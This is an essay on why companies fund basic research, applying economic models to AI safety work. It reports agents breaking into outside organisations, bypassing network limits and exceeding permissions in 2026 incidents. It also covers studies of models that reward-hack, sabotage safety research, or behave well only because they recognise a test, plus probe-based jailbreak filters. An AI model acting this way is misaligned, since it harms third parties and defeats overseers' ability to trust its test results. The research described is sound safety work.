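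Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) come closer to Stokes's question, because they counted scientific papers as well as patents. They studied awards from the US Department of Energy, which has separate offices for basic and applied research. One of its agencies, ARPA-E, works across that boundary, and ARPA-E awards were more likely than similar awards from the rest of the department to produce both a paper and a patent. This is probably the most direct evidence that one project can advance both science and technology. But the link to a use may not have been the cause, since ARPA-E also chooses and manages its projects differently, and a paper and a patent are weak evidence of a real advance in either field.

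Patient funding may matter as much as where the research question comes from. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biomedical scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long-term support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter NIH grants. The Hughes scientists produced more papers of very high impact. The comparison is imperfect because the institute picks people it expects to do well, and matching them on past achievements can't fully remove that advantage. Still, Kelly's group at Bell Labs had both a practical problem and freedom from deadlines, so some of the success that people credit to the problem may be due to the freedom.

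### Objections to Stokes's table

Narayanamurti and colleagues think Stokes paid too much attention to motives. Research on an obscure question may lead to an unplanned invention, and practical work may lead to a discovery. They would rather judge research by its long-term results, including the further research it prompts.

"RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy" replaces "basic" and "applied" with "discovery" and "invention". A discovery is new knowledge about the world, and an invention is knowledge that results in a new tool, device or process for a particular purpose. Each can lead to the other in a "discovery-invention cycle". The paper's example is a family of Nobel Prizes in physics that begins with the transistor. Engineers later developed a type of transistor in which current flows through an extremely thin layer. Klaus von Klitzing used such layers to study the Hall effect,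 the voltage that appears across a conductor in a magnetic field, and found that at very low temperatures and in strong fields it changes in exact steps. The steps are so precise that they now help define the standard for electrical resistance. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer combined layers of different semiconductors to make faster devices and better lasers, and this invention later led to the discovery of a new form of matter.

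These cases show that technology can produce fundamental science, and that the same piece of work can be both a discovery and an invention. But they are a biased sample for learning how to run research, because Nobel Prizes go to work that succeeded. The cycle is also hard to use in advance. Alferov and Kroemer did their work in the 1950s and 1960s and received the prize in 2000. A funder knows what the researchers want to find out and why, but usually knows very little about what will follow. Stokes's two questions are therefore more practical for deciding whether to fund a project, though the results are a better basis for judging that decision afterwards.

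A related complaint is that projects don't stay in one cell. The transistor group began with a device, turned to the physics of surfaces and came back to a device. Applying the table to each stage instead of the whole programme solves this, but then calling a laboratory "Pasteur's quadrant" doesn't reveal much about it. It would be more informative to know whether its managers let people move between cells when a problem requires it.

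Narayanamurti and colleagues also object to Stokes's second diagram, in which science and technology follow separate paths and meet only in use-inspired basic research. Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, gives Stokes some support by describing two streams of knowledge with stronger connections within each stream than between them. He also argues that technology gives science both new questions and new instruments. Von Klitzing's discovery is an example of technology providing an instrument. The transistor gave him something to experiment on, but no engineer needed him to explain the Hall effect. Adding an arrow for this kind of help would make Stokes's diagram more accurate, and the table could stay as it is.

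Brooks also calls the choice of a field strategic and the daily choices within it tactical, a distinction that the table leaves out. This fits the division of labour that Nelson found between Bell's managers and scientists. It also explains how the people who pay for a project can see it as use-inspired while the scientists doing it experience it as free inquiry.

### What the evidence says about companies

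Most of these studies concern research that governments or charities paid for. Hindsight is a partial exception because companies did much of the work, producing 42 percent of the new technology early in the period and more than half later on. The teams found no important difference in efficiency among companies, military laboratories and the applied research centres attached to universities. Each produced useful events roughly in proportion to its funding.

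So companies seem able to do directed research about as well as other institutions. But here the customer had chosen the problems. The Defense Department paid directly for 85 percent of the events, and defence companies paid for another 9 percent, often hoping to win its contracts. Hindsight is therefore evidence about companies working on a government's needs, and can't show how well a company chooses its own research problems.

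Brooks reports a survey of 650 industrial research executives, from 130 industries, on how relevant various academic sciences were to their technology. For most sciences, the executives rated the skills people learned much more highly than the research results. Physics was the extreme case. Executives in 44 industries rated it highly for skills, but it came almost last for results that industry could apply directly.

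A 1964 survey suggests why. It covered about 1,900 scientists with doctorates working in industry on solid-state physics and electronics. Only 2.5 percent had trained in solid-state physics, and 73 percent in other parts of physics, most often nuclear physics. These physicists had learned to do research on one subject and then used the skill on another. A history that follows ideas from paper to product would miss the contribution of this training, so both Hindsight and the patent studies probably underrate undirected research.

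Brooks also argues that assessing a technology's risks and side effects usually takes deeper scientific understanding than inventing it. Inventors can often rely on trial and error, while the people who assess the consequences may need knowledge from fields the inventors never had to consider. For example, a company can learn to manufacture a new chemical without knowing anything about groundwater, but it may need to know how water moves under the factory before it can dispose of the waste. Brooks calls research on such risks and side effects defensive research and believes it has grown faster than the search for new products, though he gives no figures. If he is right that assessment takes deeper understanding, a company may need to do much more research to make a product safe than to make it work.

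## When a company pays for basic research, and when safety qualifies

If making a product safe can take more research than making it work, a company needs a reason to pay for the extra research. Economists have asked since the late 1950s when a company will fund research that others can also use. They were mostly thinking about new products, but with two changes their reasoning also applies to safety research.

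### Why companies spend too little

Richard Nelson, the economist who studied the transistor, described the problem in his 1959 paper "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". A company pays the full cost of its basic research but can rarely predict the uses, many of which turn up in industries where it sells nothing. The benefit to people who did not pay is called the spillover. A company that counts only its own share of the benefit will turn down some research that would be well worth its cost to society.

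Nelson thought that when companies pay for any basic research, it is a sign that society does too little of it. A company spends on research until another dollar would bring it only a dollar in return. That dollar would also benefit other people, so society would gain from spending more. He conceded that the argument was not conclusive, because a dollar may not buy the same kind of research in a company as in a university.

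In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why markets underinvest in research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure it against failure, because an insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects at once. Knowledge also costs very little to pass on, so society benefits most when everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

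Knowledge is also hard to sell. A buyer can't judge the value of information until he has seen it, and by then he already has it. Patents only partly solve this problem. If tests show that a certain metal withstands great heat, another inventor may start testing related metals, and a patent law would have to be impossibly subtle to make him pay for the hint. Arrow concluded that a market economy very likely puts too few resources into invention.

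In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson identified two mistakes in his early paper. He had assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural substance, but US courts had long allowed patents on purified substances, and companies later used the same reasoning to patent isolated genes. He still thought such patents were bad for progress, because their owners can stop other researchers from using the patented material. He had also half believed that basic researchers take no interest in applications, until his study of the transistor changed his mind.

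The second mistake affects whether a company has reason to pay for the research. A company that studies its own practical problem is more likely to use the answer than one that pays for research with no use in view. But its competitors often have the same problem, so the answer is also worth more to them.

### Why some companies pay anyway

A company that understands its materials wastes less effort on things that won't work. An inventor with no theory to guide him has to try the options a few at a time, which is how *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) describes Edison's search for a lamp. By contrast, chemists who developed a new way of making sulphuric acid could rule out most of the options with pencil and paper.

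In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies do basic research with their own money. His answer, as Arora, Belenzon and Sheer summarize it in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020), was that the research often produces something the company can sell, and even when it doesn't, it prepares the company to benefit from academic science.

In the 1910s, DuPont repeatedly failed to make viscose rayon from British patents because nobody at the company knew enough to use them, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019). The company eventually had to go into partnership with a British manufacturer that had the expertise.

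These benefits have to cover the cost of the research and any harm that follows when competitors use it. The decision comes down to a short sum:

*net gain = own gain − cost of the research − loss from rivals' use*

The 2020 paper derives it from a model with two companies, only one of which does research. That company chooses how much research to do, then both choose how much to innovate, and finally they compete for customers. The researching company's profit is

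*v = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r)·d₀ − γ·r*

Here d₀ is its own innovation, d₁ is its rival's, and Π is what it earns from customers, which falls as the rival innovates more. Its research is r, at a price of γ per unit. The cost of each unit of innovation is φ, which falls as research increases. The company does best when a little more research would no longer change its profit:

*−d₀·(∂φ/∂r) − γ + (∂Π/∂d₁)·(∂d₁/∂r) = 0*

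The first term is what the company saves on its own innovation, the second is what the research costs, and the third is normally a loss, because research that leaks also makes innovation cheaper for the rival. The model doesn't determine how much research a company will do. A more inventive rival might discourage the company from doing research, or might push it to innovate more and so want more research.

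### What the data show about rivals

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that companies do more research when they use it themselves and less when rivals use it. The paper draws on about 800,000 papers that corporate scientists published between 1980 and 2015. Its 2020 draft covers 3,807 listed US manufacturers, each with at least one patent and some R&D spending.

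The economists counted a citation of a company's paper as internal use if it came from the company's own patent. If it came from another company's patent, they counted it as rivals' use and gave it more weight the more the two companies' products overlapped. In a typical year, companies whose papers drew any citations received 8.6 from other companies' patents and 3.9 from their own. Weighting for overlap cut the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the outside use probably did the company little harm. Research that helps the company that paid for it also seems to help other companies. Papers cited by a company's own patents drew an average of 1.1 outside citations, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

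Investors valued a company more highly, relative to its assets, when it used its own science, and less highly when rivals used it. The company also went on to publish more papers when it used its own science, and fewer when rivals did. Internal use predicted more research only when the science was recent or the patents citing it were among the company's more valuable ones, which suggests that managers want to see research feeding into good products.

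A promising field can attract research from a company and patents from its rivals at the same time, which would hide some of the damage rivals do. To address this, Arora and colleagues used differences in tax credits to predict how much rivals would patent for reasons unrelated to the science. They estimate that 0.63 internal citations offset one citation by a rival, so a company gains more from using a paper once than it loses when a competitor uses it once. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and the ratio is uncertain because both estimates behind it are only about twice their standard errors.

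Rivals' use of a company's science has grown faster than the company's own use of it. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its science about equally often in 1990, but by 2015 rivals' patents cited it twice as often. Companies also moved money from research to development. Arora and colleagues' 2019 history reports that research fell from about 30 percent of US business spending on research and development in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015.

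The evidence doesn't show that rivals caused most of this decline. The 2020 draft estimates that changes in the use of corporate science could account for up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate publications. That estimate appears to multiply the effect of a small change in citations by the full increase, which was about 350 percent for rivals and 150 percent for internal use. The underlying equation is in logarithms, and applying it that way to the same figures gives about 13 percent fewer papers. Publications fell by about 60 percent relative to sales, so most of the decline needs another explanation, such as less patient investors or better research at universities.

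A company can profit from its basic research, but so can others. Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, made discoveries that Apple and Microsoft turned into products, but it also gave Xerox the laser printer, which for a time repaid the company's investment. IBM was less fortunate with high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Within weeks of IBM's announcement, several universities and Bell Labs had made important discoveries of their own, so IBM would have had to share any profits.

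Companies still pay for research when they have equipment or data that nobody else has, and when they can keep enough of the results from competitors. AI companies fit this description fairly well because they have access to their own newest models. But methods can spread quickly through papers and engineers who change jobs, and most of that spread would not show up in patent citations.

### AT&T's unusual position

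AT&T had little to lose from rivals using its research, because no other telephone company could use the transistor to take its customers. AT&T owned the long-distance lines, most of the local network and the factories that made the equipment, so it could use one result in many places. Regulators also let it charge subscribers enough to cover its reasonable costs, including much of its research, which gave it a steady source of money. They could lower those charges when its costs fell, so AT&T didn't keep all the savings.

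In 1949 the US Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both parties accept. AT&T kept its manufacturing arm, but it had to license its existing patents to almost any US company without royalties and its later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications.

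The decree reduced AT&T's gain from research, because the company could no longer collect fees on the old patents or build a business in commercial computers. It increased the spillover for the same reasons. But it barely changed the loss from rivals' use, since many of the companies that benefited made things AT&T could not sell. AT&T still had good reason to pay for research that served the network, but less reason to pursue uses outside it.

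Bell Labs invented the transistor eight years before the decree, so the decree can't be why it looked for one. The decree also wasn't the only reason the invention spread, since AT&T had been selling transistor licences since 1952, though the antitrust suit was already pending by then.

A hypothetical example shows how much AT&T's position mattered. Suppose a project costs $30 million and will earn the company $50 million, but rivals' use of the results will cost it $25 million in lost business. The company would lose $5 million overall, so it declines, even if the rivals and their customers would gain $80 million. A monopoly with no rivals, whose subscribers pay half the research bill, would come out $35 million ahead on the same project. If a decree took away $10 million in licence fees, it would still be $25 million ahead and would continue the research.

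### Two changes for safety research

A company can benefit when a rival adopts its safety method. The method may make the rival a stronger competitor, as any other research might, but it also makes the rival less likely to cause an accident that turns customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators set up a joint institute to improve safety at all their plants, because a second accident anywhere would have hurt all of them.

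This gives a company a better reason to publish a safety result than to pay for one. Each company wants its rivals to be safe but would like somebody else to do the work. A company also gains less from publishing a safety method that improves its product. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with both safety and sales, so a company might reasonably prefer to keep it to itself.

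The other change is that a safety finding can stop the company that paid for it from selling its product. If Bardeen and Brattain had found nothing, AT&T would have lost the money it spent on salaries and materials, but its telephones would have kept working. An AI company that looks for dangerous behaviour in its next model may find some and have to delay the release.

Learning about a danger can be costly for a company, even though it could in theory ignore the finding. Its employees will know about the danger too, it may have promised publicly to act on such findings, and a court may later ask what it knew. A company that would pay for all the harm from an accident would still want the information, since it would delay only when delay was cheaper. But if most of the harm would fall on other people, not looking can be more profitable.

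Suppose a safety project costs $30 million and earns $35 million by making the product more reliable. Rivals also use the results, which costs the company $10 million in lost business but saves it $20 million by making an industry-wide scandal less likely. The company comes out $15 million ahead. Now suppose the project has a one-in-four chance of uncovering a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would delay the release, costing the company $150 million, but would save it $30 million in accident losses. The expected net loss from fixing it is a quarter of $120 million, or $30 million, so the company now expects to lose $15 million on the project. The company's calculation leaves out the $400 million that the flaw might have cost the public.

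Much of the cost of delay comes from customers who leave for a competitor. If the competitors were also waiting, the delay might cost only $70 million, and the project would again be worth doing. The table lists all these invented cases, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Own gain | Cost | Rivals' use | Expected delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research, close rivals | 50 | −30 | −25 | 0 | −5 |
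| The same, regulated monopoly | 50 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| The same monopoly after a decree | 40 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Safety research that cannot delay a release | 35 | −30 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Safety research that may delay a release | 35 | −30 | 10 | −30 | −15 |
| The same, if rivals also wait | 35 | −30 | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The calculation leaves out people's motives. Some founders and employees of AI companies care about the public's $400 million and will accept a lower profit to protect it. How much profit they can give up probably depends on how much money the company has to spare and how close its competitors are.

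### Four needs that go by the name of safety

An AI company might pay for safety research because it needs a dependable product, a release decision it can defend, compliance with the law, or control of systems it has not built yet. Each need has its own deadline and its own signs that the company has failed to meet it, though people often call all of this safety.

Customers complain quickly when a product is unreliable. A programming assistant that deletes the wrong files loses business within days, so research that prevents such mistakes pays for itself, much as the search for a better vacuum tube did. Other customers never buy the product at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes.

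Before it releases a model, the company also has to decide whether the model is safe enough and be ready to justify that decision to its board, the government and the press. It needs evidence that outsiders will accept, perhaps in the form of a safety case. The evidence has to cover that particular model and be ready by the launch date, so the team may settle for a test that the model passes and never find out why it passes.

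The law can make a company do work that no customer asked for, but the company has little reason to do more than the rules require. Lawmakers also can't usefully require a method that nobody has invented. For this reason, Amodei opposes mandatory interpretability tests for now and instead asks for a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Legal duties can also create demand for a product. For example, lenders must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain.

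Control of future systems has no customers yet. If the company fails to solve this problem, it may not find out until it has built a system it can't control. In some ways this resembles Kelly's search for a vacuum tube replacement, since the company expects to build these systems and will need to manage them. But Kelly had a failing part to study and knew what the new one should do. An AI company doesn't know when its future systems will arrive or how they will misbehave, and its competitors will want a solution as much as it does. So this need has the largest spillover of the four and puts the least immediate pressure on the company to spend money.

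### The companies' argument that the needs coincide

Anthropic published an early version of the companies' case in March 2023, in "Core Views on AI Safety". It argued that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so the people who study those problems need access to such models. That is a reason for alignment researchers to work at a company that has them, but it doesn't show that the company's business will lead the researchers to the right problems.

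Amodei goes further in his 2025 essay, where interpretability research serves all the needs. He writes that reliable interpretability would let Anthropic sell to banks and other customers who need explanations. It would also let the company examine its most capable models before release, as if with a brain scan, and might show whether a future model was deceiving its makers. He wants Anthropic to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest in interpretability themselves.

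This argument makes economic sense. If interpretability brings in customers, the company's own gain may cover the cost of the research without anybody having to act for the public good. The threat to competitors could also increase total research. But a commercial advantage lasts only while competitors can't copy it, and Amodei also wants the whole scientific community to take part. The two aims are compatible if Anthropic's advantage comes from having people who know how to use the results, much as Rosenberg's argument suggests. If it comes from the results themselves, the company will have a reason to keep the best ones secret.

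A method that satisfies a customer may not be enough to control future systems. An explanation of a mortgage decision has to show which facts about the applicant mattered, and the model has no obvious reason to hide them, whereas a test for deception has to work on a model that may be trying to pass it. Research on explaining decisions might well help with detecting deception, but a company could sell many explanations before finding out whether it does.

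Amodei acknowledges a gap between the science of interpretability and its uses. He describes an exercise in which one group deliberately gave a model a fault and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but he counts this as practical experience with methods that Anthropic still has to scale up. He set 2027 as the target for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model, though he expected a true scan to take five to ten years. He also worried that very powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

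His answer is for democracies to keep a lead over China and then use part of it to get interpretability ready. He expects that without a lead, competition between countries would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Countries would then lose by delaying, as in the invented example, which implies that commercial demand for interpretability may not be enough to produce it in time.

### What the companies did in 2026

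In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused training for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

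Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Three weeks after that post, Reuters reported a new model in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

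These pauses show that both companies will give up some training time when their models harm other people, but they are weak evidence about whether the companies will pay for research on future systems. Each time, a real break-in had already angered outsiders, so the companies needed reliable products and decisions they could defend, whatever they believed about the longer term. The pauses were also short, and each company released a major model soon afterwards.

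OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September, when it said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to an agent that got around network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links the pause to incidents during the summer.

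OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters attributes the decision to OpenAI's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the best evidence for the companies' case, because OpenAI paid for research that could stop a release and then gave up the release when the result was bad, while its competitors went on selling.

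But customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its permissions, and after the attack on Hugging Face an accident with the next model would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI. The company therefore had a commercial reason to wait as well as a public safety one. The known cases are also a biased sample, since a company that finds a problem and releases the model anyway has little reason to announce it.

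Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more capable models, comes closer to a case where the needs conflict. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, even if no accident had happened. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions let Anthropic loosen its limits if another developer was pressing ahead dangerously, but not merely because it lacked a lead. A serious argument for the change is that pausing without a lead might have let a less careful company develop the most capable models. But the delay Anthropic will accept for safety now depends more on how fast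 its rivals are moving.

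## Four pieces of safety research traced from need to result

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what company-funded safety research finds and whether anyone uses it. All four come from Anthropic and are well known because they produced something, so we can't use them to judge how often such projects fail.

### Reward hacking and how it spread

Reward hacking means earning reward in training without doing the task, as when a coding model tampers with its tests. Such a model is useless to customers who want working code. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked the more general question of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

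They first trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later study of the same models, reports that the model cheated on a large share of the tasks and also started to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Further safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in longer coding tasks that it did on its own.

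The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training saying that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread. This is probably because the model already associates cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating normally strengthens the rest, whereas cheating that the developer has permitted is no longer a sign of bad character.

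Inoculation does little for the customer, who still gets a model that cheats. To stop the cheating, developers have to close the loopholes in their training tasks, and inoculation limits the damage from the loopholes they miss. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique in training Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment outside Anthropic, at the non-profit Redwood Research. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, and 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. They also put hints about how to cheat in the model's instructions. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across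 runs. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

They also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. In a separate test, similar documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions that were previously unrelated to it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. A model can apparently hold the right belief and still generalise badly, so the explanation of why inoculation works is incomplete.

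The evidence for the remedy is mixed too. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from it. Two papers from October 2025 share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The one subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment" found that instructions that more strongly provoke the fault in the untrained model usually inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. This fits the idea that training has less to change when the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, although three instructions that provoked a lot of flattery inoculated poorly. The one subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time" found that some prompts can still bring out the suppressed fault, as did *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After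 Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

Of the four projects, this one fits Pasteur's quadrant best. It started from a fault in the company's own training and led to a general claim about how models learn, along with a remedy. The researchers partly created the fault by feeding the model documents about cheating. That weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce the same result, but it doesn't change what they were trying to find out.

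### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an alignment assessment that put the model in unusual and extreme scenarios. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misalignment measured by Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. But the new model was much better than earlier ones at recognising a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic was about to release the model and could no longer rely on its measurements.

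Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave without it. They changed the model's internal activity rather than rewriting the tests to look real, because it is very hard to make a test realistic enough to fool a capable model for long.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find a direction, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. Adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs is called steering. Lindsey's team used a single pair of prompts to find a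 direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent.

That increase has two possible explanations. The model may have behaved more as it would in real use because it was less able to recognise the test. Or the steering itself may have caused the bad behaviour, since subtracting a direction alters everything the model computes afterwards. Google DeepMind researchers say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

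A later experiment shows that the second reading is a serious possibility. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and Anthropic's researchers found that internal features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model became more aggressive when the researchers blocked those features, because it had been using them to recognise when an action was too dangerous. A direction for "this is a test" could also contain some general caution, and removing it would then make a model behave worse in real situations as well as in tests.

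Subtracting random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance that large has the same effect, and testing the model's ordinary abilities would reveal general damage. Neither check would catch a direction that mixes recognition of tests with caution. The steering may also have removed only part of the evaluation awareness, as Google DeepMind acknowledges by calling the problem partially mitigated. So the 8 percent could be too high or too low. It still shows that the 0 percent depended on something inside the model that researchers could change, and that was enough to stop Anthropic from treating the original score as proof of good behaviour.

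Anthropic used the approach again in its assessment of Mythos Preview. Astral Codex Ten quotes the company's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly misuse and going along with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. According to the blog, nobody knows how much of the awareness the suppression removed, and the definitive solution is to make tests that are harder for the model to recognise. Anthropic made some of those too.

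Where the project belongs in Stokes's table depends on when we say it began. If it began with the broken test, it belongs in Edison's quadrant. Lindsey's team needed a result before the release, used a very simple method, and didn't have to work out how the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind's researchers say the key result was an application and that a highly incomplete understanding was enough, which they take as support for their own research strategy. But steering came out of earlier interpretability research, much of it motivated by curiosity about how networks represent concepts. If the project began there, it started in curiosity, served a release audit and added little general understanding. Either way, it doesn't quite fit Pasteur's quadrant, because the search for understanding and the practical need came at different times.

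### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards once a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company therefore needed a safeguard it could cite when it released such a model. It had to find out whether a separate filter could block dangerous help without spoiling the product for everyone else.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described their answer in the 2025 paper "Constitutional Classifiers". They first wrote a constitution, here a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model used the list to generate many example requests and answers in many styles and languages, and the team used these examples to train two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.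 If a new danger appears, the team can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

On real traffic, the filter raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 extra refusals in every 10,000 conversations, which annoyed some users. It also made the model more expensive to run by adding 23.7 percent to the computation needed. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

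Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in a January 2026 paper, "Constitutional Classifiers++". The new system judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Checking every exchange this way with a large classifier would take a lot of compute, so a linear probe screens them all first.

A linear probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests that a particular concept is present, in this case harmful content. The main model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the larger classifier. The team reported that the system refused 0.05 percent of conversations in production traffic and needed about 40 times less computation than their own design without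 these savings. That design was not the 2025 filter, so the 23.7 percent did not necessarily fall by a factor of 40.

These savings made it cheaper for Anthropic to keep the filter running. Of the four needs, the release decision was the reason for the filter, and the needs of ordinary customers shaped its design. A filter that blocked every dangerous answer and one in ten harmless questions would have met the first need, but no business would keep it for long.

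The 2025 version belongs in Edison's cell, since its makers wanted a working filter and weren't asking a general question about how models work. The 2026 version is harder to place because it uses the model's activations, and its success confirms that they contain usable information about harmful content. But a probe can't explain how the model produces that content, and Astral Codex Ten points out that a probe is only as good as the examples its makers used. I would put the 2026 version in Edison's cell too, because its engineers applied what interpretability researchers already knew about directions and concepts. This is the usual flow from science to technology in Stokes's second diagram.

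### A "global workspace" in language models

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models contain anything that works like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many parts of the brain can read. The researchers took no position on whether models have experiences. They also had a practical need in mind, because a model may recognise a test or consider a deceptive plan without writing it down, and an auditor who reads only the output will miss it.

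Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later in the text. Suppose *h* is the list of activations at some layer and position *t*, and *f* is the list at the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would change *f*, and averaged the answer over positions and over a thousand prompts:

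*J = average of ∂f(t′) / ∂h(t)*

The averaging matters because in any one prompt a concept may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. The lens then turns any set of activations into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

*scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))*

Here *W* is the model's own table for converting final activations into tokens, *norm* rescales the numbers, and *softmax* turns them into shares that add up to one. An auditor reads the tokens with the highest scores. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns that the lens picks out. About 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

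To test whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers swapped one for another. In one test, they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Partway through the layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, the answer changed to match the new pattern 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

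The researchers also tested whether swapping any representation of "spider" would have done the same. They built another representation of each hidden concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, although that part held only roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variation. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

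The model does some things without using the J-space. After a swap, it said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space patterns brought multi-step reasoning close to zero and left simple classification almost unharmed. This finding is more general than any in the steering project, and it also helps auditors see where the lens may fail. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might run without using the J-space.

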